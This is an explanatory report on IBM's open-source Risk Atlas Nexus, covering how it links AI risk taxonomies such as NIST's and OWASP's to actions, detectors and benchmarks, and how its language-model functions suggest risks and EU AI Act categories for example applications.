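# IBM Risk Atlas Nexus: an open-source tool linking AI risk taxonomies, controls and evaluations

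## What Risk Atlas Nexus is and why IBM built it

Risk Atlas Nexus is an open-source project from IBM Research that brings published lists of AI risks together in one database. It records which entries on different lists correspond, and links entries to countermeasures and tests. IBM released it in 2025 and renamed it AI Atlas Nexus late that year. Nexus is short for either name.

IBM built Risk Atlas Nexus because the many published lists of AI risks overlap but use different names, definitions and levels of detail. Companies use these lists because someone usually has to write down what could go wrong with an AI system before it is put to work. Suppose a bank has reviewed its AI systems using IBM's list and marked its customer chatbot with "hallucination", meaning that the model produces false statements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends actions against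 much the same problem but files them under "confabulation", so nothing in the bank's records leads to those actions. Somebody has to read both lists, decide that the two words mean the same thing, and repeat this for every other risk and every new list.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Nexus, describes firms that would like to adopt a newer list of risks but have already sorted their systems by an older one. The paper also describes a similar gap in testing. Researchers share many datasets and benchmarks (standard tests that score a model), but most benchmark results aren't labelled with the risk they relate to, even when the test could help assess it. Approving a system is also slow manual work, in which business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers gather facts about where it will run and who will use it, then choose safeguards.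 The paper argues that software could take over part of this work, but only if the underlying information is structured. That seems right, though the paper doesn't estimate how much work the mismatch between lists causes.

A risk taxonomy is a published list of AI risks with definitions, sorted into groups. An ontology formally defines the kinds of thing in a subject and how they can be related. The one behind Nexus, IBM's *ai-risk-ontology*, includes kinds such as risk, risk control, evaluation, dataset and AI model, and lets a control be linked to a risk it detects. A knowledge graph stores particular entries and links that follow an ontology's rules. The Nexus graph, for example, records that a certain detector catches a model inventing calls to outside software.

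### The AI Risk Atlas

Nexus grew out of the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's own taxonomy of AI risks. Before generative AI became common, IBM Research had built open-source toolkits for measuring fairness, explainability, privacy, uncertainty and resistance to attack in conventional models. Those toolkits did not account for hallucination or prompt-based attacks. Bagehorn and colleagues write that new risks were appearing faster than anyone could build ways to measure them.

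IBM's AI Ethics Board responded with a white paper, *Foundation models: Opportunities, risks and mitigations*, which the Atlas builds on. A foundation model is a large model that many different applications can share. Nexus lists the Atlas's creation date as 6 March 2024, but *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites the Atlas as a 2023 work.

IBM wanted to create a shared vocabulary, find out which risks still lacked good measurements or remedies, and identify which risks matter for a particular use. Firms that work with the Atlas go through the list and decide whether each risk applies to their application. They plan a response to the risks that apply and document the rest to show that they considered them.

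The original Atlas has four categories, which sort risks by where they arise:

- Input risks lie in the training data. Prompts do not belong here, despite the name, and the entries themselves carry the label "training-data".
- Inference risks arise while a trained model is in operation, and include attacks through prompts.
- Output risks concern what the model produces and how people use it.
- Non-technical risks concern law, governance and society.

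The Atlas groups the risks in each category into dimensions such as fairness, privacy or robustness, and the same dimension can appear in several categories. For example, the Atlas has separate entries for personal information in the training data, in a prompt, and exposed in a model's output, and a firm would need a different remedy for each.

Each entry has a name, a short description, a category, an identifier, a web address and a "concern" that explains why the risk matters. The risk's page in IBM's documentation also names related risks in other taxonomies and gives a public example if IBM has one. Entries are also tagged by their connection to generative AI: "traditional" for risks that conventional models share, "amplified" for older risks that generative AI makes worse, and "specific" for new ones. Of the 67 risks in the March 2025 version of the paper, 11 are traditional, 32 amplified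 and 24 specific, so nearly two thirds predate generative AI in some form.

Some entries contain errors. In that version, the description of "extraction attack" defines a different attack (attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces sensitive facts about people in the training data), and the concern given under "prompt priming" is about jailbreaking. A human reader will notice such errors and move on, but they matter more in Nexus, where a language model uses these definitions to suggest risks for an application.

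The number 67, which also appears in one of the project's notebooks, is out of date. In July 2025 Bagehorn and colleagues revised their paper and added a fifth category for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by choosing their own steps and tools. IBM had already extended its earlier list of risks that March in its white paper *AI agents* (2025). The agent risks in IBM's summary sheet *Agentic AI* include misaligned actions, redundant actions and "tool choice hallucination".

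The counts in the revised paper add up to 95 risks, including 22 new agentic ones. The other six new risks are all in the inference category, which grew from 12 risks to 18 and now has nine kinds of prompt attack. The remaining categories stayed the same size. The total of 95 is best cited as of July 2025, because IBM edited the Atlas again that October. IBM's short summary of the Atlas on the Nexus site still describes four categories and omits agents.

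### From a reference work to software

The Atlas by itself is documentation for people to read. Nexus turns it into structured data, puts other organisations' taxonomies beside it, and adds the mappings, which are recorded links between a risk in one taxonomy and its counterpart in another. It also adds things that a firm might do about a risk. In IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a worked demonstration that IBM ran on 27 November 2025, the graph held:

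- 556 risks from all taxonomies together
- 254 actions, meaning steps for people to take, such as aligning development with privacy and copyright law
- 17 risk controls, such as a detector for sexually explicit text
- 24 evaluations, including the benchmark TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully
- 38 incidents, among them press reports of Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulting its users
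- 26 datasets and 53 documents

Old comments in the code list totals of 518 risks, 237 actions and 13 controls, so the graph has been growing. It now has 556 risk entries but only 24 ways to test for them and 17 controls, and a firm looking for remedies in Nexus will mostly find written recommendations.

A Python library gives access to all this. A program can use it to look up a risk and follow its links, or to send a plain-language description of an application to a language model and get back a list of risks that may apply. The library can also draft answers to the compliance questionnaires that firms fill in before they deploy a model.

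IBM wrote the ontology in LinkML, a modelling language whose files convert into standard linked-data formats. It took the concept of risk mainly from AIRO, an earlier ontology based on the draft EU AI Act and ISO risk management standards. These choices should make it easier for outsiders to connect their own tools, which matters because the project depends on contributions. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, the page for the software package, describes the ontology as a starting point for the community to extend.

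The first version of the paper is dated 11 March 2025 and lists twenty authors in alphabetical order. Vejsbjerg and four of the others, all at IBM Research, published a conference paper on the system on 14 March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. That paper still uses the old name, although its code link leads to the project under its new name.

The tool was renamed in or around November 2025. The last release under the old name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is dated 14 November, and IBM's demonstration on 27 November used the new name. Version 1.2.2 followed on 23 April 2026. The AI Alliance's *AI Atlas Nexus* page gives both names.

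IBM publishes Nexus under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the code, commercially or not, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. In a general notice on its public repositories, IBM describes the contents as open-source projects rather than IBM products, disclaims any duty to provide updates, and states that it will not maintain the code. The statement about maintenance looks like boilerplate in the case of Nexus, given the release in April 2026. Still, a firm that builds its approval process on Nexus has no guarantee of further releases.

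### Which taxonomies the graph contains

The graph in the demonstration of 27 November 2025 held eleven taxonomies, which is a better count for that date than the eight named on the package page or the nine that Vejsbjerg and colleagues mention in their conference paper. Unlike the package page, the graph includes Google's ShieldGemma content categories and a collection from the Australian science agency CSIRO, and it splits the MIT AI Risk Repository into two taxonomies. The paper probably describes an earlier state of the graph, because a leftover comment in the demonstration's code gives the expected number as nine.

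| Taxonomy | Publisher | Purpose | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Atlas | IBM | General catalogue for firms that build or deploy AI | 95 (July 2025) |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Problems that IBM's Granite Guardian models detect in text, such as profanity and violence | – |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, by domain | MIT | Subject areas of risk, such as exposure to toxic content | – |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, by cause | MIT | Whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether on purpose, and when | – |
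| Generative AI profile | NIST | Risks of generative AI, with recommended actions; accompanies a voluntary US framework | 12 |
| AIR 2024 | Academic researchers | Categories drawn from government regulations and company policies | – |
| AILuminate v1.0 | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Hazards that a safety benchmark tests for | – |
| Unified Control Framework | Credo AI, a governance software company | Risks paired with controls for company use | at least 41 |
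| Top 10 for LLM applications, 2025 | OWASP, a software security non-profit | Security weaknesses in applications that use language models | 10 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Harmful content that Google's ShieldGemma models detect | 4 |
| Responsible AI patterns | CSIRO | Good practice, and the groups of people with a stake in it | – |

IBM's demonstration gives a total, but a separate count only for NIST. Dashes in the table mark the missing counts. The figure for Credo comes from the numbering of the entries.

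The total of 556 overstates how many distinct risks the graph covers. Toxic language, for example, appears in the Atlas, NIST's profile, the MIT repository and the lists that go with detector models. The mappings exist to link such overlapping entries. Some taxonomies also split one risk into many entries. AIR 2024 has nine for attacks that extract private data from a model, one for each kind of data, such as health records or location.

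Many of the AIR 2024 definitions also read like instructions for grading a model's answer, and some are reversed, so that, taken literally, they describe good behaviour as the risk. The graph defines the "life support" risk as a model that refuses to give detailed instructions for running life-support systems autonomously, and the "accounting" risk as a model that gives detailed, responsible advice on accounting rules. Anyone who plans to check an application against AIR 2024 should read the definitions first.

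Differences between editions can also cause confusion. The graph labels its NIST entries with the name of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guidance from 2023, but the twelve risks come from the generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024. The graph uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, but in March 2025 the Atlas page on hallucination pointed to version 1.1. A firm whose records use the older numbering cannot assume that the codes still match.

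The eleven taxonomies in Nexus leave out some well-known frameworks. None is for the EU AI Act, although the ontology has a field for recording which of the Act's risk categories a system falls into. Nexus also omits ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is unrelated to IBM's Atlas. It doesn't include the frameworks in which the leading AI developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Nexus touches on these risks, since NIST's profile has an entry for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is aimed mainly at ordinary business users.

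A firm that needs one of the missing lists can add it. Each custom risk takes four lines of text, giving its identifier, name, description and taxonomy. But the new risk has no links to anything else in the graph, and until somebody adds them, the firm has the same problem the bank started with.

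## How one risk is linked across taxonomies and to controls

Nexus solves the bank's problem by linking the Atlas's "Hallucination" to NIST's "Confabulation". The graph that IBM published in November 2025 marks the two as an exact match and lists 18 recommended actions under NIST's entry. A program can start from the word in the bank's records, follow the link and return those actions.

### The hallucination entry

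The Atlas classifies hallucination as an output risk in the robustness dimension and tags it as specific to generative AI. It defines hallucinations as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or input, and lists "lack of faithfulness" and "lack of groundedness" as other names. According to the Atlas, false output can mislead users and be incorporated into later work.

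In March 2025, as a screenshot in the paper by Bagehorn and colleagues shows, IBM's documentation page listed two related risks: NIST's "Confabulation" and "LLM09: Overreliance", from version 1.1 of the OWASP list. The graph connects hallucination to several other things:

| Entry | What it is | Connection to hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | NIST risk | Exact match |
| "AI" and "Post-deployment" | MIT categories for who causes a harm and when | Related matches |
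| 18 actions | NIST recommendations | Through Confabulation |
| TruthfulQA | Benchmark | Direct |
| Answerability Determination | Add-on for IBM's Granite models | Direct |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. It fits the Atlas's definition poorly because a model that repeats a popular myth fails the test, even though its answer may agree with its training data. The benchmark also doesn't check answers against a supplied document, which a bank would want to do if its chatbot answers from the bank's own policies.

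Answerability Determination is closer to what the bank needs. It judges whether a question can be answered from the passages given to the model, before the model answers. But when IBM ran the library's lookup for add-ons related to hallucination, it returned an empty list, even though the data contained such a link. According to a comment in the code, the lookup should have returned one result.

### Whether the names mean the same thing

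NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and notes that people informally call it hallucination or fabrication. The choice of term is partly stylistic. NIST's profile, as quoted by HITRUST, an organisation that publishes security requirements, reports complaints that "hallucination" makes software sound human. HITRUST treats the two as distinct concepts and names confabulation as the threat, because it considers confabulation almost always unwanted but hallucination often a feature of systems that generate text partly by chance.

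The definitions also cover slightly different cases. If a model summarises a contract and adds a true fact that the contract doesn't contain, the summary arguably counts as hallucination in the Atlas because it is unfaithful to its input, but it isn't confabulation because it isn't false. This difference would matter to someone scoring a detector, but it hardly matters to someone looking for recommended actions, so the exact match seems justified for that purpose.

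OWASP's "Overreliance" is a different risk from hallucination, because it is a person's mistake in believing a model's false output. The Atlas's own entry for "Over- or under-reliance" would have been a more natural match. The link from hallucination is still useful, since false output does more damage when people trust it too much.

OWASP then changed what the code LLM09 stands for. In the 2025 edition it is "Misinformation". OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines this as false or misleading information that appears credible. It names hallucination as a major cause and also mentions biases from training data. The new LLM09 is therefore closer to hallucination than the old one was, though broader. A firm that updated its records by number alone would happen to get a sensible link for hallucination but a bad one for over-reliance. Nexus reduces this risk by putting the year in its OWASP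 identifiers, as in "llm022025".

### The data model

Nexus keeps "Hallucination" and "Confabulation" as separate entries, each with the definition its publisher gave it. The LinkML schema allows a risk to belong to at most one taxonomy and one group, but to have any number of mappings, actions and detectors. If a mapping is wrong, someone can remove it without changing either taxonomy.

IBM's *Class*, the schema's reference page for risks, defines a risk as a state of uncertainty about an AI system that could lead to harm. Vejsbjerg and colleagues drew on both AIRO and the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) for this idea. DPV describes the handling of personal data, and *Risk Extension*, by Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues, adds terms for risk to it. Nexus uses AIRO's own web identifier for its risk class, so software built around AIRO can recognise a Nexus risk without a translation table.

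The main classes are:

- **Risk**, such as hallucination
- **Risk control**, a measure that maintains or changes a risk
- **Action**, a step to remedy a risk
- **Evaluation**, which can be a benchmark, a metric, a question or a combination of these
- **Incident**, a reported case that refers to one or more risks
- **AI model** and **AI system**, kept apart because a product such as ChatGPT can contain several models

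The incident class has fields for severity, likelihood, impact and status, but all four are empty in the incidents that IBM printed. A firm can use these incidents as examples of what has gone wrong, but not to rank its risks.

IBM stores the data as YAML, a plain text format that people can read and edit. LinkML can convert it to RDF, which expresses facts as three-part statements (this risk, exactly matches, that risk), or to OWL, which adds logical rules. IBM also provides a converter to Cypher, a language for loading and querying graph databases. Firms that write their own queries are safer keeping to one version, because IBM has renamed some fields. For example, "exactMatch" in the November 2025 output is "exact_mappings" on the later schema page.

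### How Nexus records a mapping

IBM keeps the mappings in tables that follow SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. Each file begins with general information, such as the licence, the date and the abbreviations for each taxonomy, followed by one row per mapping. Scripts convert the rows to YAML and add them to the graph.

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* gives a sample row that links "Violent Crimes", a hazard in the AILuminate benchmark, to the Atlas's "Harmful output":

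| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject_id | new_prefix:my-risk-1-id | Identifier of the first risk (a placeholder here) |
| subject_label | Violent Crimes | Its name |
| predicate_id | skos:relatedMatch | How the two risks correspond |
| object_id | ibm-risk-atlas:atlas-harmful-output | Identifier of the second risk |
| object_label | Harmful output | Its name |
| mapping_justification | semapv:ManualMappingCuration | A person made the mapping |
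| author_id | my_author_email_address | Who made it |
| mapping_date | 2025-03-31 | When |
| comment | A sample mapping | Free text |

The prefix "skos" refers to the Simple Knowledge Organization System, a web standard for linking vocabularies. Nexus uses five of its relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The concepts are interchangeable for a wide range of searches | Confabulation and Hallucination |
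| Close match | They are interchangeable for some searches | Toxic output and NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" |
| Broad match | The second concept is broader | Evasion attack to NIST's "Information Security" |
| Narrow match | The second concept is narrower | NIST's "CBRN Information or Capabilities" to Dangerous use |
| Related match | They are associated in some other way | Violent Crimes and Harmful output |

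"Related" is a reasonable choice for the sample row because the two risks overlap but neither contains the other. AILuminate's hazard covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes, and the Atlas's risk covers language that leads to physical harm. An answer that explains how to carry out a kidnapping falls under both. Dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products could be harmful output without involving any crime. Praise for a massacre would count under "Violent Crimes" even if it led to no harm.

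The order of the two risks matters for broad and narrow matches, but not for related ones. The narrow match in the table looks backwards, because the graph records the Atlas's "Dangerous use" as the narrower risk. The Atlas defines that risk as using a model solely to harm people, which covers far more than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why related matches cannot be chained

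Two risks in the graph can be connected through a third without being roughly equivalent. For example, Granite Guardian's "Profanity" is a related match for the Atlas's "Toxic output", which is a related match for AILuminate's "Violent Crimes". Both links make sense, because toxic output includes swearing and can include threats. But a chatbot swearing at a customer is a very different risk from one helping someone commit murder, and the graph doesn't link "Profanity" directly to "Violent Crimes".

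Each related match in a chain may rest on a different similarity, so the risks at either end may have nothing in common. MIT's causal categories make this problem worse. "Post-deployment" is a related match for 41 Atlas risks, including hallucination and the impact of AI on jobs. Those two risks are therefore only two steps apart, but they are linked only because both can happen after a model goes into use.

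SKOS defines exact matches as transitive, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Suppose the bank adds its own risk, "invented answers", and maps it exactly to Confabulation. A program may then infer that it also matches Hallucination, without the bank recording that link. Close matches are not transitive, because small differences can add up. An inferred exact match may still be wrong if someone misjudged one of the mappings it depends on.

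This distinction is easy to overlook when using the library. When IBM searched it for risks related to toxic output, it returned 13 entries in a single list, without labelling which were close matches and which were only related. Toxic output has no actions of its own, so the demonstration collected the actions of all 13. This gave 47 results, 36 of them distinct. Most came from two NIST risks that are close matches, but three came from Credo's "Dangerous or violent content", which is only a related match. Someone should check that those three make sense for an application whose problem is bad language.

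### Proposing and checking mappings

Every new taxonomy needs mappings to the existing ones, and comparing every pair of risks by hand takes a long time. The library therefore has a function that suggests mappings, described in IBM's *Library convenience methods*. The function takes a list of new risks and a list of existing ones, and works in one of two ways.

The default method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the library can search for existing risks whose embeddings are similar to a new risk's. The other method prompts a language model to assess whether two risks might be related. IBM's example uses Granite 20B Code Instruct, a model built for programming, with a setting that adds some randomness to its answers, so two runs could produce different mappings.

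A firm that wants to add its own taxonomy would work through these steps:

1. Write the risks in a YAML file, put it in a folder and give the library the path, as IBM shows in its instructions for custom risks.
2. Write the mappings by hand, or run one or both of the proposal methods.
3. Have a person check the resulting SSSOM file.
4. Convert the file to YAML and save it with the graph's other mappings.

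IBM labels automatic mapping experimental and calls human review essential. It also invites firms to contribute their taxonomies and mappings to the public project, where a careless mapping would affect other users.

Neither IBM's documentation nor the two papers on Nexus give a measure of mapping quality, such as how often experts accept a proposed mapping or how often two experts agree. Some mappings in the graph look questionable. IBM's output contains a narrow match from NIST's "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", which concerns abusive imagery, to the Atlas's "Human exploitation", which concerns the pay and working conditions of people who help train AI models. The definitions have almost nothing in common, though the names sound related. The graph also lists "Violent Crimes" as a related match for Granite Guardian's "groundedness" risk, which concerns answers that stray from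 their source documents.

Some pairs also appear twice, and NIST's entry for violent and hateful content lists AILuminate's "Hate" as both a close and a related match. One possible cause is the sample script for mapping whole taxonomies, which runs both proposal methods and combines the results without removing duplicates. These examples are easy to find in a small part of the graph, but they don't give an error rate. Two people independently reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen mappings would give a much better estimate.

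Users of the library also can't easily tell which mappings to distrust. The SSSOM format has fields for who made each mapping and how, but a risk record in the graph holds only the identifiers of the matching risks. To find out whether a person or a program proposed a mapping, users have to check the original table.

The mappings also cover taxonomies unevenly. The sample script skips AIR 2024 as a mapping target, and the AIR 2024 entries in IBM's output have no mappings. A firm that uses AIR 2024 gets definitions from Nexus but little help matching its risks to those in another taxonomy.

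### Detectors and actions

Vejsbjerg and colleagues use "risk control" for both automated detectors and manual actions, but the graph stores detectors and similar measures as risk controls and written recommendations as actions. It also stores the measures that Credo calls controls as actions, so a search for "controls" alone would miss them.

A detector runs alongside an AI system and flags risky text. The Granite Guardian models, for example, can look for social bias and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text given to a model. IBM's printed detector records contain little more than a name and the risk detected, and the description and web address are blank. A firm can learn from Nexus that a detector exists, but must look elsewhere to find out how to run it and how often it is wrong.

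This part of the graph has little on hallucination. NIST's "Confabulation" has no detector attached. Granite Guardian's "Function Calling Hallucination detection" catches invented calls to outside software, so it wouldn't flag a chatbot that quotes the wrong overdraft fee.

The actions, which Bagehorn and colleagues extracted from NIST's guidance, give more detail. Each record includes the recommendation, the NIST risks it addresses and the kind of work it belongs to, such as governance and oversight. The first letters of each action's code show which of NIST's four functions it falls under: govern, map, measure or manage. Of the 18 actions for confabulation, ten fall under measure, five under manage and three under govern. One of the measure actions, MS-2.5-003, is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before and after deployment. The bank could do this, but its staff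 would have to decide who checks the answers, how many they check and how often.

### Larger collections from OWASP and MIT

Two other projects do parts of what Nexus does on a larger scale. OWASP's crosswalk of September 2026 covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, more than twice the number of taxonomies in Nexus. It focuses on security, so it would suit a team defending a system against attackers better than a compliance office that also has to consider bias or copyright. MIT's mitigation repository contains over 2,200 mitigations from 47 frameworks, more than eight times the number of actions in Nexus.

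A firm that wants ideas about what to do will find more in MIT's collection. Nexus is more useful to a firm that already has risk labels in its records and wants software to find the actions, detectors and tests linked to them. The two could be combined, since Nexus accepts custom actions and risks, but someone would first have to link MIT's mitigations to the risks they address in the Nexus graph.

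## How the library finds risks for a medical chatbot

A firm that has not yet labelled its systems with risks can describe an application in plain language, which the project calls an intent, and have a language model suggest which risks may apply. Vejsbjerg and colleagues use the example of a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and advises them, taking their medical history into account. The chatbot also points out possible medical problems and makes recommendations to the patient or a healthcare provider.

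### The demonstration step by step

IBM's online demonstrator lets people try this without writing code:

1. The user types in the intent.
2. The user picks a taxonomy and a judge model, which is the language model that decides which risks apply.
3. The demonstrator lists the potential risks. For the medical chatbot, these include "Data Privacy", "Information Integrity" and "Confabulation".
4. The user opens one of them, such as "Confabulation", to see its definition and the related risks, controls and benchmarks in the graph.
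5. The user downloads the results as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Colleagues can discuss the file, or developers can build further checks on it.

All three names come from NIST's profile, so the example presumably uses that taxonomy. The model can only return risks from the chosen taxonomy, so someone who picked ShieldGemma's four categories of harmful content would get no warning about patient privacy.

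The paper names these three risks but doesn't print the full list. NIST's profile has only 12 risks, and several of them fit almost any chatbot. The developers would learn very little from a list containing ten of the 12.

### What goes into the prompt

The library builds a prompt from the intent and the taxonomy's risks, including their definitions, and asks the model which ones apply. IBM documents these settings for the function:

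| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | AI Risk Atlas | Sets the list that the model chooses from |
| Maximum number of risks | No limit | Caps the length of the answer |
| Batch mode | On | Assesses the risks together; when off, the library handles each risk separately |
| Worked examples | None supplied by the user | Show the model what a good answer looks like |
| Zero-shot only | Off | Makes the library ignore any worked examples |

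Batch mode is faster than asking about each risk separately, but the model has to consider a long list of definitions at once and could overlook some. In IBM's demonstrations of other functions, a query took two to five seconds, so 95 separate queries for the Atlas would take roughly three to eight minutes. That seems a reasonable wait for a medical product, though IBM's documentation doesn't compare the accuracy of the two modes.

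IBM's *Risk identification* notebook, a document that combines code with explanations, sets a maximum of five risks from the Atlas. This limit keeps the list readable but can exclude risks that matter. The function returns risk records without a score or a reason for each choice, so a reviewer can't tell how close a sixth risk came to being included.

The notebook uses Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model. A firm can run it on its own computers, which avoids sending details of an unreleased product to an outside service. The library also works with models on IBM's watsonx platform.

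### Worked examples

A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes several. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to reason step by step before answering, often by showing it examples with the reasoning written out.

IBM's *Add your own Chain of Thought (CoT) templates* explains how firms can write their own examples. Despite the title, its example for risk identification has only an application description and a list of risks, with no reasoning connecting them. From this example, a model can learn which kinds of risk IBM tends to list, but not why they apply.

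IBM's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the user supplies no examples. The function reference states that the library then uses a zero-shot prompt. But according to the templates page, risk identification uses a file of examples that comes with the library, and the notebook states that a user's own examples override those in the file.

The second account seems more likely because the library loads the example file and has a separate setting for turning examples off, which would be unnecessary if they were off by default. Both accounts could be partly true if the library uses a zero-shot prompt only for taxonomies without examples in the file. A firm can avoid the uncertainty by supplying its own examples or turning on the zero-shot setting.

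The difference matters for the medical chatbot because IBM's example for the Atlas describes almost the same chatbot. The example lists 12 risks. Four concern a lack of transparency, and three concern the data: bias, unclear origins and inaccessible training data. The other five are improper usage, incomplete advice, improper retraining, and effects on human agency and on affected communities.

Someone who enters the medical chatbot and selects the Atlas may therefore get roughly IBM's own answer, which would be little evidence of the model's judgement. IBM's answer is also questionable because it includes neither hallucination nor any privacy risk, although the demonstration with NIST's list identified both confabulation and data privacy. A model that follows this example could overlook the same risks in other healthcare applications. A hospital using the Atlas would do better to write its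 own examples.

### Compliance questionnaires

The risk identification notebook applies the function to an assistant that summarises insurance claims and suggests replies for customer support agents. It uses five taxonomies, but IBM published it without the resulting lists of risks. IBM did publish results for the same assistant from other functions, which give some idea of how the models behave.

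One function drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire. IBM's *Auto assist questionnaire* uses seven questions about the application's domain, environment, techniques, intended user, purpose, use and subject (the person it affects). With a zero-shot prompt, Granite 3.3 8B correctly identified the support agent as the user and the customer as the subject.

Other answers were poor. The model listed every option in the question about which techniques the assistant uses, including video processing, image segmentation and reinforcement learning, though the intent mentions only responses, recommendations and summaries. It also described the assistant's purpose as helping "as a compliance officer". That phrase probably came from IBM's prompt, because an answer about a different application is also written from a compliance officer's point of view.

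The model put the assistant in the "Risk and Compliance" domain. But in IBM's *Domain identification*, an earlier demonstration from May 2025, Granite 3.2 8B chose "Customer service/support", which fits much better. The model version and the wording of the intent both differed, so either could explain the change.

The few-shot version worked better in IBM's one test case, a tool that analyses opinions on social media. Granite chose "Marketing" as the domain and named text classification and sentiment analysis as the techniques, in line with IBM's reference answers. IBM then had a second model, Gemma 3n, score the answers for relevance. The answers on domain, environment, techniques and use each scored 0.5, exactly the pass mark, so the software reported a 100% pass rate. IBM gave Gemma only each answer and its explanation, without the question or the reference answer, so these scores are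 very weak evidence of accuracy.

### Tasks, capabilities and attack tests

Another function identifies the AI tasks in an application, such as generating or summarising text. IBM's *AI Tasks identification* applies it to the insurance assistant. IBM's *AI Capabilities Identification* then maps tasks to the capabilities the system needs and the model add-ons that provide them.

Identifying a risk doesn't show that a particular model has it, so IBM offers an optional extension that passes identified attack risks to ARES, a separate tool that tests how well an AI system withstands attacks. The chatbot's developers could use the extension to check for weaknesses an attacker might exploit, but they would need other tests to find out whether the chatbot gives patients incomplete advice.

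### Rating severity under the EU AI Act

The library can also rate the severity of an application's risks under the EU AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on more dangerous uses of AI. The rating applies to the application as a whole, not to each risk on the list. A language model first extracts five attributes from the intent:

- **Domain**, the sector in which the system operates
- **Purpose**, what it is meant to achieve
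- **Capabilities**, what it can do to achieve this
- **AI user**, whoever deploys and manages it
- **AI subject**, the person it directly affects

For the medical chatbot, these might be healthcare, triage, symptom assessment, a hospital and its patients. The model then assigns one of five labels: excluded, prohibited, high-risk exception, high risk, or limited or low risk. It also gives its reasoning and a relevant passage from the Act.

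In *Risk categorization*, Salwala applied this to the insurance assistant and to a system that assesses students' academic performance and loan eligibility. Granite rated the insurance assistant "Limited or Low Risk", but its description of the assistant included sentiment analysis and chatbot integration, which aren't in the intent.

Granite rated the student system "High Risk" because it affects access to education. Its explanation left out the Act's provision on creditworthiness. Granite had cited that provision in the insurance case but concluded that it didn't apply there. The label for the student system seems right, but a compliance officer who relied on the explanation would miss one of the reasons for it.

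IBM's *Risk Categorization* credits the two prompt templates behind this function to work led by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 138 possible uses of facial recognition and classify each under the Act. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as an experienced judge with access to the whole Act. GPT-4 classified 10 uses as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk.

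Three compliance experts then reviewed each classification, and GPT-4's label matched the majority view in 94.5% of cases. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 49.1% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The 94.5% figure probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the experts saw its label and justification before giving their own view, and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have defaulted to its label. One of the study's three attention checks was a prohibited use with a false low-risk label, but participants had to pass only two of the three, so someone could miss the false label and still take part.

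Some disagreements were about how to interpret the law. GPT-4 rated identifying suspects in recorded video as high risk, partly because the relevant ban covers only real-time identification. Two experts thought the use should be prohibited, while a third wanted it rated limited or low risk.

The 94.5% figure doesn't apply to Nexus, because IBM's demonstration uses a much smaller model, covers any kind of application and has five labels instead of three. Granite also has to extract the five attributes from free text, whereas GPT-4 had already written each use in terms of those attributes.

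### Accuracy figures from an earlier IBM system

The only evidence in the conference paper on Nexus is positive informal feedback and reports of customer interest. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024), which describes the forerunner of Nexus at IBM, includes some measurements. The earlier system starts from the same medical chatbot intent, fills in a compliance questionnaire and uses the answers to identify risks. It then recommends a model, runs relevant benchmarks and suggests countermeasures. For the medical chatbot, it identified the task as "Generation" and included "Toxic output" among the risks.

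A shorter paper of the same name, by Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues, explains how the questionnaire answers affect the risks. If a model only sorts inputs into a few fixed classes, toxic language becomes a low priority because nobody outside sees the model's raw output. Human oversight, if the description includes it, can reduce other risks. A wrong answer can therefore lead to a wrong list of risks.

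Daly and colleagues tested the questionnaire function on 42 intents that a language model had written. A language model also drafted the reference answers, and people validated them. The model under test was Granite 3 8B Instruct, which gave these results:

| Type of question | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot, user picks from suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
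| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | – |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

Examples clearly help, especially with multiple-choice questions. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they allow the model up to two extra suggestions alongside the correct answer and assume the user will recognise the right one. Artificial intents may also be clearer than the descriptions busy staff would write.

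These figures measure how well the model fills in forms. Neither paper on the Usage Governance Advisor measures how many relevant risks the system finds or how many irrelevant ones it adds. As a rough illustration, if a model judged each of the Atlas's 95 risks as accurately as it answered the yes-or-no questions, it would get about 18 wrong. The true number could be much lower or higher, since some risks are obvious and others depend on details the intent leaves out.

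### Missed risks, long lists and varying answers

The medical chatbot's intent doesn't state whether a clinician checks the advice, how long the hospital keeps patients' messages or whether children will use the service, so a model has to guess these details or ignore them. Questionnaire answers drafted from the same short intent add no new facts until a person corrects them.

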